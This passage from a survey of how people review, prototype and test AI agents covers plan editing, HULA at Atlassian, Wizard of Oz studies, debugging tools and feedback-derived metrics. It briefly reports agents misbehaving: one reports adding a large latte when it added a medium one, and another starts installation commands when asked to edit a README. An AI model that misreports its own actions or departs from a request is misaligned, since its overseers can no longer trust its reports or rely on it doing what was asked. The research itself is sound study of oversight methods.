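Thirteen people from an industrial research lab, all daily users of language models, tried AMBIPOM and a simpler version that offered only global comments and low-level edits. They started from plans that could contain errors and answered four questions with each version. The extra options did not improve the results. Participants answered 71% of the questions correctly with the simpler version and 63% with the full one, a difference of only four answers out of 52, and took slightly more than eight minutes per question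 with either. But they found high-level edits less tiring than editing single boxes and arrows. Because people revised the plans in both versions, the study can't show whether their involvement led to better answers than the planner alone.

Participants rarely stuck to one way of working. They typically wrote a comment to make a large change and then fixed the details by hand. Ten of the 13 inspected the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Of their 178 comments, 169 told the planner what to do ("split this node") and nine described what was wrong. Participants also checked less carefully as the session went on, and some eventually accepted results that merely looked plausible.

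One participant compared global comments to rolling dice and avoided them for fear of ruining the plan. He, Kim and colleagues tested this risk on a benchmark of 1,150 faulty plans, made by adding one known fault at a time to 200 correct ones. The planner received a precise written instruction for repairing each fault. For every type of repair, an average of at least 97% of the steps that needed no change stayed the same after global comments. The figure was 100% after targeted comments, as expected, because they don't let the planner change other steps.

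Targeted comments did worse at producing a correct plan. For mathematics problems, the researchers ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers. Global comments led to the right answer in 84% of cases and targeted ones in 54.5%, with large differences between types of repair:

| Repair needed | Correct answers after global comment | Correct answers after targeted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% |
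| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% |

Targeted comments protect the rest of the plan, but often fail when the repair changes how steps connect. Showing the planner the whole plan while it rewrote the selected steps raised the average for targeted comments to about 66%, still well below the average for global comments. A targeted comment is safe for rewording a step, but a global comment is the better choice when a step is missing. However, the benchmark's global comments named the affected steps by number, and vaguer ones might do more damage.

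Reviewers also have fewer faults to catch when the planner is better. In a test where three models each wrote 200 plans, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Most of the faults were wrong links or mismatched inputs and outputs, which software could partly check. A plan without these faults can still have a goal the user didn't want, but the test hardly covered this because its questions had clear answers.

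### Approving a plan before the code exists

Atlassian, which makes the project management software Jira, built HULA (Human-in-the-loop LLM-based Agents) for its own engineers, who review its plans in their daily work. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes how it performed. An engineer picks a Jira issue, and a planning agent lists files likely to be relevant. The engineer can correct this list. The agent then writes a plan of what to change in each file, which the engineer can edit, send back with instructions or approve. A coding agent writes the changes only after the engineer approves the plan, and it uses compilers and other checking tools to correct its own errors. The engineer reviews the code too, and can then open a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change into the company's code.

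Atlassian made HULA available to 2,600 practitioners between July and September 2024. Over two months, the issues on which they used it progressed as follows:

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
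| Colleagues accepted the change | 56 | 59% |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues regard the 82% approval rate as a sign of good plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to an accepted change. Most of the others fell through after the engineers had seen the code. Some engineers may have approved a doubtful plan because generating the code took little effort and they could learn more from it than from the plan. In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes fitted the issue, and 33% that the code solved it. The 13% figure may understate how useful the plans were, since engineers could also copy the code to a separate branch and finish it themselves, which the pull request count may miss. The researchers don't report how often engineers edited a plan before approving it, and they had no comparison group that went straight to code. The deployment therefore shows that plan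 review can fit into ordinary work, but not how many errors it prevents.

HULA's trials without human feedback suggest what engineers could add by correcting a plan. The planning agent found 86% of the files that needed changing on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Atlassian's own past issues. Missing context is one possible cause. Atlassian's issues were much shorter, with a median of 75 tokens compared with 295, and the researchers note that its teams share much of their knowledge in meetings and chats. The company's issues also involved more programming languages and more files per change, which may have contributed to the gap. An engineer who corrects the file list can supply some of the knowledge that was never written down.

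HULA ran on GPT-4, and with current agents fewer issues would drop out between planning and coding. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 accepted pull requests. The company has kept plan review in its newer workflow. According to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, agents turn ideas into plans that a person can review, revise and approve. The agents then work in the background and ask people for more context when they need it.

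### The limits of a specification written in advance

Among the 88 engineers who described difficulties with HULA, 14 said it was hard to go back and change an earlier stage. They wanted to move between planning and coding, particularly when a change was partly right. Their complaint supports a general objection to early approval. According to *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an article on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, a large system requires too many small decisions to foresee, and developers discover the real constraints and special cases only while they build. The first specification is therefore a hypothesis to revise. *Conversation*, an earlier discussion on the same site, calls the inability to foresee everything "Upfront Specification Impossibility" and argues that agile methods allow for it, whereas the waterfall model did not.

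The claim is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem, despite its name. The experiments described so far fit it fairly well. The user of the iris classifier learned what the approved use cases lacked only from the prototype, and the agents in *Asuka-Bench* did better with a vague request and three rounds than with full requirements and one round.

The same article also raises a problem for review in general. Programmers discover weaknesses in a design as they write code, because they have to decide where each responsibility belongs. A reviewer who reads finished code checks whether it matches the intention and rarely faces those decisions. If agents do all the building, the people who approve the specification may never find the weaknesses that would have led them to revise it.

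Early review can still be useful, and the article itself says that specifications have value, but all this weakens the case for treating a single approval as final. An approved plan records what the client believed before anyone tried to build the system. If an agent later meets a case the plan doesn't cover, it should report it instead of guessing. When the requirement changes, the earlier approval should lapse, as in the AppLooper design by He, Liang and Liang. *iReDev*'s shared store would also suit such revisions, because a late correction to the list can reach the other documents.

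*Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* (2024) proposes involving people at the start and end of each iteration instead. People first decide which scenarios the software should handle. Agents then do the work, and users decide whether to accept the result. The system also stores these decisions and suggests them for later tasks with similar requirements, which saves effort but could carry one client's preferences into another client's software.

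*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* recommends having the agent write in a domain-specific language, a small notation for one subject, so that its output is easier to review. In the article's example, a test of a distributed database consists of short statements about which client writes what to which server, instead of code full of technical detail. A reviewer can read the test as a description of an experiment, and a compiler rejects statements in an impossible order before anyone reviews them. Designing such a notation takes considerable work and several rounds of trial and revision.

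Some requirements must be right before the agent builds anything. For example, a company already knows who may authorise a payment, so it shouldn't find out from a trial run that the agent got this wrong. The layout of the payment screen can wait until users have a prototype to try.

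## How are agent prototypes tested with users?

The plan for a booking agent may require the agent to ask the traveller before it pays. Developers have to watch people use a prototype to find out whether travellers will understand the question and still be looking at the screen when it appears, because they can't tell this from reading the plan.

Observing users can reveal when an agent misreads their intentions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' conversations with coding agents, describes a case where a user asked for an update to a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word, evidently seeing nothing unclear in it. A reviewer who read the request in advance would probably have approved it too.

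Badly timed interruptions are just as hard to spot on paper. A question that breaks a programmer's concentration might be welcome ten minutes later, when the task is finished. Unclear controls are another problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, separates limited visibility, where users can't tell what the agent is doing or will do next, from insufficient control, where they can't easily pause or redirect it. A design with a pause button can have both problems, because the button doesn't help a user who doesn't realise that the agent is about to make a payment.

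### Four ways to watch people use an agent

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they carry out a task. The researcher learns what they expected at each step, which a recording of their clicks would not show. However, people who have to comment on an agent pay more attention to it than they otherwise would.

In a contextual inquiry, the researcher observes people doing their own work in their usual setting and asks about it as it happens. In a field trial, people use the prototype in their daily work for days or weeks. The researcher is absent and relies on usage logs and questionnaires, so the behaviour is more natural but the reasons for it are harder to discover.

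In a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden person plays the part of the agent, so no working agent is needed. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study agents that operate a computer by clicking, scrolling and typing. Each of 20 participants typed requests into a chat window and watched them being carried out on a website by a researcher who controlled the mouse from another room. The researcher could post a "task completed" message with a keyboard shortcut, and participants could press a button to interrupt. Participants learned only at the end that a person had been playing the agent.

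The method allowed the researchers to plan the agent's mistakes. A real agent would not have made the intended mistake at the intended point for every participant. Participants either booked a holiday rental or shopped online, and each had six tasks. In one, the request could refer to two items with the same name. In another, the agent got stuck in a loop because it was looking for an option that didn't exist, and in a third it chose the wrong option without any sign of trouble. Two tasks carried a risk, one of spending money and one of contacting another person.

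Participants disagreed about what the agent should do with an ambiguous request. Some wanted it to make a reasonable guess if little depended on the choice. Others wanted it to stop and ask, and one feared being led to the wrong product without learning that there was another. Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, often because they wanted to give it a new instruction. One, whose agent couldn't find a yellow product, wanted to tell it to forget about the colour and move on.

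Participants consistently wanted to approve anything irreversible, but not every step before it. One was happy for the agent to log in and enter the payment details as long as it stopped before the final click. In the task with a social risk, the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service. A participant found this "a bit scary" and expected the agent to ask first whether it was a good time, a reaction that a developer might not have predicted.

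The participants also said that an agent's actions should always be visible on the screen, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't follow them closely in real use, because watching the agent would save them little time. One pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough if the user is looking elsewhere. The test kept participants watching the screen, so it probably overstates how many errors they would catch at home or at work. It also can't show how often a real agent would go wrong, because the researchers decided that in advance. All 20 participants worked for one technology company and already knew something about such agents.

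The person who plays the agent in a test also affects the result. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), a researcher with experience in mechanical engineering played agents that talked to designers in a computer-generated voice while the designers worked. The researcher had instructions to pay special attention when a designer moved to a new sub-task or hesitated. A person can hear hesitation and respond with tact. If the agent that developers later build cannot, users may find its interruptions much less welcome than the test suggested.

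### What designers need in order to build such prototypes

Wizard of Oz tests don't require a working agent, but designers eventually need one. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people at a large technology company what building one involves. Six had professional expertise with agents: two machine learning engineers, a software engineer, two quality assurance engineers and a product designer. Five others used such agents, and one had no experience with them. The experts described how they had built an agent or something similar, the others tried a mock agent, and everyone commented on examples of existing designs.

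From these sessions the researchers identified five activities, and they combined the findings with earlier literature to derive what a prototyping tool should offer:

| Activity | What the designer works on | What the tool should offer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Which tasks the agent may do and what it knows about the user | Limits on tasks and personal information |
| Designing the information display | What the agent shows of its actions, and where | Control over its appearance in the chat and on the page |
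| Designing the interaction | When the agent asks, confirms or carries on alone | Ready-made components for questions and confirmations |
| Running the prototype | Trying it by hand or with test programs | A place to run, pause and stop it |
| Understanding its behaviour | What the agent received and produced at each step | Help with debugging |

The sixth capability, building without writing code, applies to all the design work. Participants said even a single agent takes a lot of engineering, which keeps designers from trying several versions.

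Liang and colleagues then built a tool with these features, AgentUXlab, and gave 14 other employees 30 minutes to design an ordering agent for a coffee chain's website. The participants thought aloud and ran their agents on the real site, logged in to an account with payment details. All of them alternated between designing and running their agents. One had the agent report as much as possible about each action, then ran it and found "way too much text". Another made the agent ask for a lot of input because they wanted to know exactly what it would do, but then decided that this was too much work for the user.

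The same participant had also hidden the agent's actions on the page and did not notice that it put four croissants in the cart. Many others missed such quick actions or lost track of whether the agent was running, waiting or stuck. The agent's account of its reasoning was also unreliable. In one run, it added a medium latte but reported adding a large one.

In these sessions, participants expected customers to want little detail, but needed a lot of it themselves to judge whether the agent was working. One participant, who displayed only the names of the agent's actions, could not work out its strategy when it searched the menu pages one by one for oat milk. A prototype therefore needs a detailed view for its developer and a sparser one for the people who test it.

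The participants in this study played the customer themselves. They could notice that the agent talked too much, but because they knew how they had designed it, they would have had trouble seeing that a newcomer would misunderstand one of their questions. Liang and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test in controlled studies, since all the participants came from one company and worked on a single task under time pressure.

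### ProAIDE, from first prototype to field trial

The development of ProAIDE, the coding assistant that suggests code quality improvements without being prompted, used two of these methods in succession. ProAIDE is part of Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains.

The first prototype looked for moments when a programmer might want help. When a programmer asked the editor's AI to change some code, a model judged whether the request was ambiguous, for instance because it asked for a repair without including the error message. If the programmer rejected an AI edit, ProAIDE offered an explanation or an alternative. When the programmer committed changes, saving a finished set to the project's history, ProAIDE offered to review them.

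Seven professional developers at JetBrains tried the prototype in contextual inquiries of about an hour. Each worked on a familiar project of their own and thought aloud, and an interview followed. The researchers drew four design principles from these sessions and from earlier literature.

The first principle is to offer help at the right time. One developer treated writing code and improving it as separate steps, and wanted a review only when the code felt ready. The second is to make suggestions relevant to the current work. Developers liked not having to explain the context, but found some suggestions repetitive or too general. The third is to explain each suggestion and let people inspect it. One developer felt that accepting a large edit all at once was too risky and preferred several small ones. The fourth is to leave the user in control. The prototype opened its chat panel automatically,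 which developers found intrusive.

They also said they often rejected a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of it. A usage log would have recorded both as dismissals. Without the conversation, the researchers might have rewritten the suggestions when the problem was the timing.

In the revised version, a small cue appeared near the cursor, and the developer chose whether to open the chat. Each suggestion had a short title, a reason and a piece of code, and ProAIDE changed the file only on request. The researchers also gave the model the user's original request and rewrote its instructions to discourage repetition.

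*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* is less clear about whether the inquiries produced the commit trigger. It lists this trigger among three in the first prototype, but a later passage mentions only two and reports that the developers recommended adding prompts after commits. The discrepancy matters because the commit trigger later performed best.

The field trial ran in May and early June 2025. Fifteen developers completed it, each using Fleet for five working days on their usual projects. The logs recorded 229 suggestions. Developers opened 52% of the 155 that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request, and 31% of the 39 that followed a rejected edit. They actively dismissed 62% of that last group, and one developer compared them to advertising. The gap between 52% and 46% could easily be chance, given so few ambiguous requests. The lower rate after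 rejected edits is more convincing, although a few developers may account for many of the suggestions.

In the final survey, the 15 developers generally found ProAIDE easy to use but had less trust in its suggestions. It scored 72.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, which is above average. Of the developers, 93% found it quick to learn and 66% thought it helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered the suggestions reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One developer complained that the review after a commit merely summarised the changes and presented them as suggestions.

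The researchers also report that developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion that ProAIDE offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds for one they had requested. They see this as a sign of efficiency, but the difference may have little to do with who started the conversation, because the two groups contained different kinds of suggestions. Examples that the developer had to adapt made up 42% of the requested suggestions and 15% of the unprompted ones, which were mostly ready to apply. The researchers also used a statistical test that requires matched pairs, but they drew 33 sessions at random from each group.

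The number of active computers fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth. The rates of opening and dismissing suggestions stayed stable, but the people who remained may have been those who liked the tool. To protect privacy, the researchers collected no code and could not link the logs to the survey answers, so they could not check whether the code improved or ask why a particular person had dismissed a suggestion.

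The trial revealed problems that the published themes from the one-hour sessions do not include. Long chats deteriorated until the model repeated its plan without carrying it out, and one developer could not tell when to use the chat and when to use the AI commands in the editor. However, nobody used the first prototype in the field for comparison, so the study shows how developers received the revised version but can't show how much the inquiries had improved it. Isolating the effect of a revision requires comparing versions, and an agent's developers can also use ratings from deployed agents to do this.

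### Pausing, editing and rerunning a prototype

A user can show a developer that an agent went wrong, but often not where the error began. In a team of agents, the cause may lie dozens of messages before the visible failure. Five developers at Microsoft described this problem in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). A single task could produce more than 50 or 100 messages, which they saved to a text file and read afterwards. To test a change, they had to restart the task and wait for the agents to reach the critical point, where the error might not recur.

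Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to shorten this loop. The developer can pause the agents, step through their messages one at a time and send a new message to one agent or all of them. The developer can also go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows each attempt as a new branch next to the old one, so the developer can compare them.

AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message so that a developer can return to an earlier point in a test. Deleting the later messages would not be enough, because an agent may have since opened another web page. For the agent that browses the web, the saved state includes the page's address and the position on the page. The restored state is only approximately the same, since the tool can't save everything that was happening inside the website. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't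 be reversed at all, so a developer testing a booking agent would need a test account that cannot buy real tickets.

The user study had two parts and used a team of five agents that had failed to answer two research questions correctly. One question was how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks batted in the 1977 season. In the first part, six people looked for the agents' errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a version that lacked resetting and the diagram. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

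In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two of the eight got the right answer, and both had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Late edits had to outweigh a long history of earlier messages. Participants still rated resetting at 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand the agents.

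The low success rate has several possible causes. The sessions were short, and the researchers had chosen tasks that the agents consistently failed. Participants also didn't know enough about how the agents worked. Some asked the browsing agent to visit three websites, although it could handle only one step per instruction, and nobody dared to change the agents' permanent settings. When an edit seemed to work, participants couldn't be sure it had, because the model might have produced a better answer by chance. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. Even then, the developer has to change the prompt or tool that led to the faulty message.

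A similar tool, a debugger, gave clearer results with a different kind of fault, bugs in the program that controls the agent. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, asked 12 students and doctoral candidates to study runs of coding agents, half of them with ordinary log files and half with the debugger. In two tasks that required finding such a bug, participants with log files succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts and those with the debugger in 6 of 10. On questions about what an agent had done, the two groups scored almost the same, 64% and 67%.

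One of the bugs stopped the agent's changes from reaching the code, although the tool reported success. AgentStepper displays the code after each change, so the discrepancy was easy to see. Hutter and Pradel attribute the improvement to this display and to one-sentence summaries of each event. The participants examined recorded runs, so the result provides little evidence about the value of pausing and editing. It suggests that reviewers of a trajectory should see the state of the files or the database next to the agent's messages.

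All these tools require a developer's time for every failed run. *DoVer* (2025) describes manual editing as effective but hard to scale, and automates it by choosing a small change, rerunning the trajectory and measuring whether the agents get further.

### How many testers are enough?

A common rule in usability testing is that five people will find most of the problems. It comes from a formula by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer. Let p be the share of the problems that one tester finds on average. Each tester then misses a given problem with probability 1 − p, and all n testers miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of problems that at least one of them finds is therefore

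1 − (1 − p)^n

*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) reports that a single tester finds 31% of usability problems on average across many projects. At that rate, five testers find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, of the problems.

The figure of 31% comes from conventional software, where a confusing menu is there for every tester. An agent may show a fault in some runs and not in others. Suppose it does so in a fifth of runs, and a tester who encounters the fault notices it with the usual probability of 0.31. The chance that one tester finds it falls to 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.062, and five testers find it with a probability of only about 27%:

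| Testers | Fault present in every run (p = 0.31) | Fault present in a fifth of runs (p = 0.062) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 6% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 10 | 98% | 47% |
| 15 | over 99% | 62% |

The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative rather than measured. They assume that each tester performs the task once, the runs are independent, all testers are equally likely to notice the fault, and an intermittent fault is as noticeable as a permanent one when it occurs. On these assumptions, it would take about 29 testers to reach the 84% that five achieve with a permanent fault.

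Repeating the task is cheaper than recruiting 24 more people. If each of the five testers tried it five times, the 25 attempts would raise the probability of finding the fault to about 80%. This estimate is optimistic, because someone who overlooks a fault once will probably overlook it again. Simulated users can supply many more runs, but those runs are useful only if they detect what people would notice.

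Even for ordinary software, the formula gives only an average. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. Nielsen's rule also applies only when the testers use the system in similar ways. For two very different groups, such as frequent flyers and first-time passengers, he recommends testing three or four people from each.

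Nielsen argues for small tests mainly because they leave money for more of them. He would spend a budget for 15 testers on three rounds of five, with a redesign after each round, because a redesign may fail to solve a problem or may create a new one. This remains good advice for agents, but the later rounds are harder to interpret. If a fault occurs in a fifth of runs and the redesign did not affect it, five testers who each try the task once have about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5) of missing it. The developers could then wrongly conclude that they had fixed the fault. They can check by running the task that exposed the fault many times before and after the redesign and comparing how often the fault appears.

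## How is written feedback turned into tests and fixes?

People who try a prototype leave comments such as "the agent clicked a disabled button again". Suppose this comment is about the booking agent, which clicked the "Pay" button on an airline's website six times and gave up. The website keeps the button disabled until the traveller accepts the fare conditions. A developer has to find those clicks in the trajectory, work out why the agent repeated them, and fix the cause. The developer also needs a test for this behaviour, because the next few runs may go well by chance.

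The cause of a failure is often hard to find. If the tool that reads the page doesn't report that the button is disabled, the developer should repair the tool. If the tool does report it but the prompt doesn't cover failed clicks, adding an instruction may be enough. If the agent has both the report and the instruction and still keeps clicking, the system may need a different model, or a rule in the program that blocks a third identical click. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models. The practitioners collected evaluation data but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or document retrieval, so they didn't know what to change.

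### Reading trajectories by hand

The usual remedy is error analysis, in which people read failed trajectories and sort the failures by type. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading each trajectory from the request to the final state and taking free-form notes. The reader then marks the first upstream failure, the earliest error that led to the later ones. If an agent's plan sent it to the wrong part of a program, the reader records the plan as the failure, not the bad edits that followed. After reading all the trajectories, the reader groups the notes into about five to ten themes.

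*AgentRx* (2026) uses a slightly different rule. Its three annotators recorded every failure and then marked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. Under this rule, a booking agent that clicks a disabled button twice, then accepts the fare conditions and pays, has made an error but not a critical one. The annotators merged and redefined their categories until new trajectories showed no new kinds of failure. They then froze the definitions, labelled the remaining trajectories and relabelled the earlier ones. Without the relabelling, a rise in some type of failure might only mean that the annotators had broadened its definition.

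Two people can read the same trajectory and label it differently, so researchers measure their agreement. The share of identical labels is a poor measure when a failure is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers check 100 trajectories for repeated clicks, each finds them in ten, and their labels match in 90 cases. By chance they would both say "yes" in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no" in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The reviewers agreed on 90% of the trajectories, but of the 15 that at least one of them marked,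 both marked only five.

Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labelled 50 of 800 trajectories from agents that carry out research tasks. They agreed more easily on visible contradictions, such as code that did not match the written report, than on flaws in how an agent monitored its own reasoning. The researchers treat their findings about these flaws as less certain.

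Reading trajectories is slow, so several teams now leave part of it to a model. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 trajectories of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and quoted evidence for them, and then two people read each complete trajectory and decided every label. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. These values may be somewhat too high, because two people who start from the same draft can agree by accepting it. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, people do less. A model describes the earliest clear mistake in each failed trajectory, people help to group the descriptions into categories, and a model assigns each mistake to a category. This takes less human time, but if the model identifies the wrong step as the earliest mistake, the people who review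 the categories are unlikely to notice.

### Fixes suggested by a list of failure types

There is little evidence that error analysis leads to better agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the accounts behind its advice are not controlled results. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) went further than most in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by trying repairs based on their analysis.

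Six experts analysed 150 trajectories from systems in which several agents work together, each spending more than 20 hours on the task. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group covers faults in the system's design, such as when an agent repeats a step or doesn't stop when it should. The clicks on the disabled button would count as a repeated step. The second covers failures between agents, such as when one withholds information that another needs. The third covers failures of checking, such as when a result is accepted without being properly verified.

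To test the definitions, annotators labelled five trajectories in each of three rounds, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but 15 trajectories is a small sample for 14 types of failure, and some types may hardly have occurred in it. A model judge then labelled 1,642 trajectories. Its agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.77.

The researchers used the results to repair ChatDev, the automated pipeline whose agents talk in pairs and which AISD outperformed. ChatDev succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) at first, 11 (34.4%) with rewritten prompts and 13 (40.6%) with a different arrangement of the agents. The larger gain is five tasks, which could be luck. One of the repairs to another system, AG2, made no significant difference. The experiment also lacked a comparison with developers who tried to improve ChatDev without the list. Developers can use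 a label such as "repeated step" to know what to look for in a trajectory, but they still have to work out whether the prompt, the tool or the model caused the problem.

### From comments to metrics with AutoLibra

Because experts who read for 20 hours are expensive, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, built a method that turns short comments into metrics, which are named kinds of behaviour that a model judge can score. A person reads a trajectory step by step and writes one comment about it, which took the annotators less than five minutes. They were asked to name particular good or bad behaviours and to avoid remarks such as "The agent is good at solving the task".

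The language model GPT-4o first splits the comment into separate points and finds the part of the agent's trajectory that each point refers to. Each point becomes an "aspect", which records the behaviour, the feedback on it, and whether that feedback is positive or negative. For the disabled button, the behaviour would be the six clicks and the feedback would be negative. One user of a travel-planning agent praised its consistent itinerary but complained that the agent froze near the end, which produced one positive and one negative aspect. Most trajectories yielded only one or two aspects.

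Another model, o3-mini, then clusters the aspects from all the trajectories by behaviour. Praise and complaints about the same behaviour go together, so a complaint that an agent froze and praise for one that answered quickly both belong under responsiveness. The comment about the disabled button might join praise for an agent that tried another route after a link failed, under a metric such as "changes its approach after a failed action". The model is instructed to group only very similar behaviours, but not to tie a metric to a single website. An ordinary statistical clustering method had mostly sorted the comments by task, which would have put all the comments about flights in one group regardless of what the agent had done.

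Each metric gets a definition and lists of good and bad examples. The model judge reads each trajectory and marks it +1, −1 or not applicable on each metric. A metric's score is the number of positive marks divided by the total number of positive and negative marks. If 12 trajectories get +1, 8 get −1 and the metric doesn't apply to another 20, the score is 60%.

Some metrics don't need a judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using code to check output that has a fixed structure. If the log records each click and the state of the button, a few lines of code can count the clicks on disabled buttons.

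Language model judges don't always follow the criteria that developers give them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion for each of 1,000 medical conversations and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may have been faulty. Even so, a developer should test a judge on trajectories with known faults before relying on its scores.

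### Coverage and redundancy

AutoLibra also checks whether the metrics capture what people commented on. The judge's +1 and −1 marks are called traits, and a model tries to match each aspect of the comments with a trait of the same trajectory and the same sign. Two measures follow from this:

- **Coverage** is the number of aspects with a matching trait, divided by the number of all aspects.
- **Redundancy** is the number of traits that match no aspect, divided by the number of all traits.

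This invented example uses three runs of the booking agent and three metrics: changing approach after a failed action (A), keeping to the price limit (B) and not asking for the same information twice (C).

| Run | Aspects in the comment | Judge's traits | Matched aspects | Unmatched traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicked a disabled button again (−); found a cheap flight (+) | A −, B + | 2 | 0 |
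| 2 | Asked for the passport number twice (−) | A +, B +, C − | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Kept to the price limit (+); sounded rude (−) | B −, C + | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 aspects | 7 traits | 3 | 4 |

Coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and redundancy is 4/7, or about 57%. The two missing aspects in the third run have different causes. No metric covers rudeness, so the developer should add one. A metric for the price exists, but the judge's assessment differed from the user's, so the developer has to check the trajectory to see which was right.

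Redundancy can be high even when the metrics are sound, because people who write one short comment per trajectory will leave out most of what they saw. In the second run, the judge correctly noted that the agent had kept to the price limit, which the user didn't mention. Redundancy is more useful for choosing between sets of metrics that cover the comments about equally well. AutoLibra generates 20 sets with between four and 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It then repeats the search with similar numbers of metrics. Coverage stopped rising at about six to ten metrics.

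The best coverage ranged from 60% for Sotopia, a collection of simulated social conversations, to 88% for two collections of web tasks. Coverage was less than 5% lower for comments that had not been used to make the metrics. Leaving out the examples attached to each metric lowered coverage by up to 30%. People checked samples of the models' work and marked 95% of the grounding, 92% of the judge's scores and 90% of the matches as fully correct. Nobody checked the clustering directly, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 aspects by hand.

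Metrics can cover nearly all the feedback and still be of little use, because a vague metric such as "does the task well" would match almost any comment. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *From Feedback to Checklists*, which used doctors' comments on about 22,000 clinical notes written by AI. They had a model turn the comments into a checklist of 25 yes-or-no questions, and compared it with a baseline of ten questions that a model had written without seeing any comments. The feedback checklist covered 98.8% of the comments and the baseline covered 97.8%. But when the researchers predicted each doctor's star rating from the questions that the doctor's comment touched on, they were right 70% of the time with the feedback checklist and 62% with the baseline. On 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, only the feedback checklist gave the preferred notes significantly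 higher scores.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a judge could apply each question. They took ten notes that satisfied the question, had a model rewrite them so that they no longer satisfied it, and checked whether the judge now answered "no". They dropped any question for which the judge answered "no" less than 70% of the time. A developer could do the same for the booking agent by inserting repeated clicks into good trajectories. A question that passes this test may still not help. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve a judge's evaluations, and that the unhelpful items often resembled ones people had written.

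### Do the metrics lead to better agents?

Zhu and colleagues used AutoLibra, which turns comments into metrics, to improve an agent that plays Baba Is AI, a text-based puzzle game. The player pushes blocks of words to change the rules, for instance so that touching a key wins the game. In each of three rounds, two of the researchers collected 18 trajectories from six of the game's 40 tasks, with one comment on each. AutoLibra produced metrics from these comments, and the researchers rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores. In one case, the agent often failed to recognise what would win the game, so they added worked examples to the prompt.

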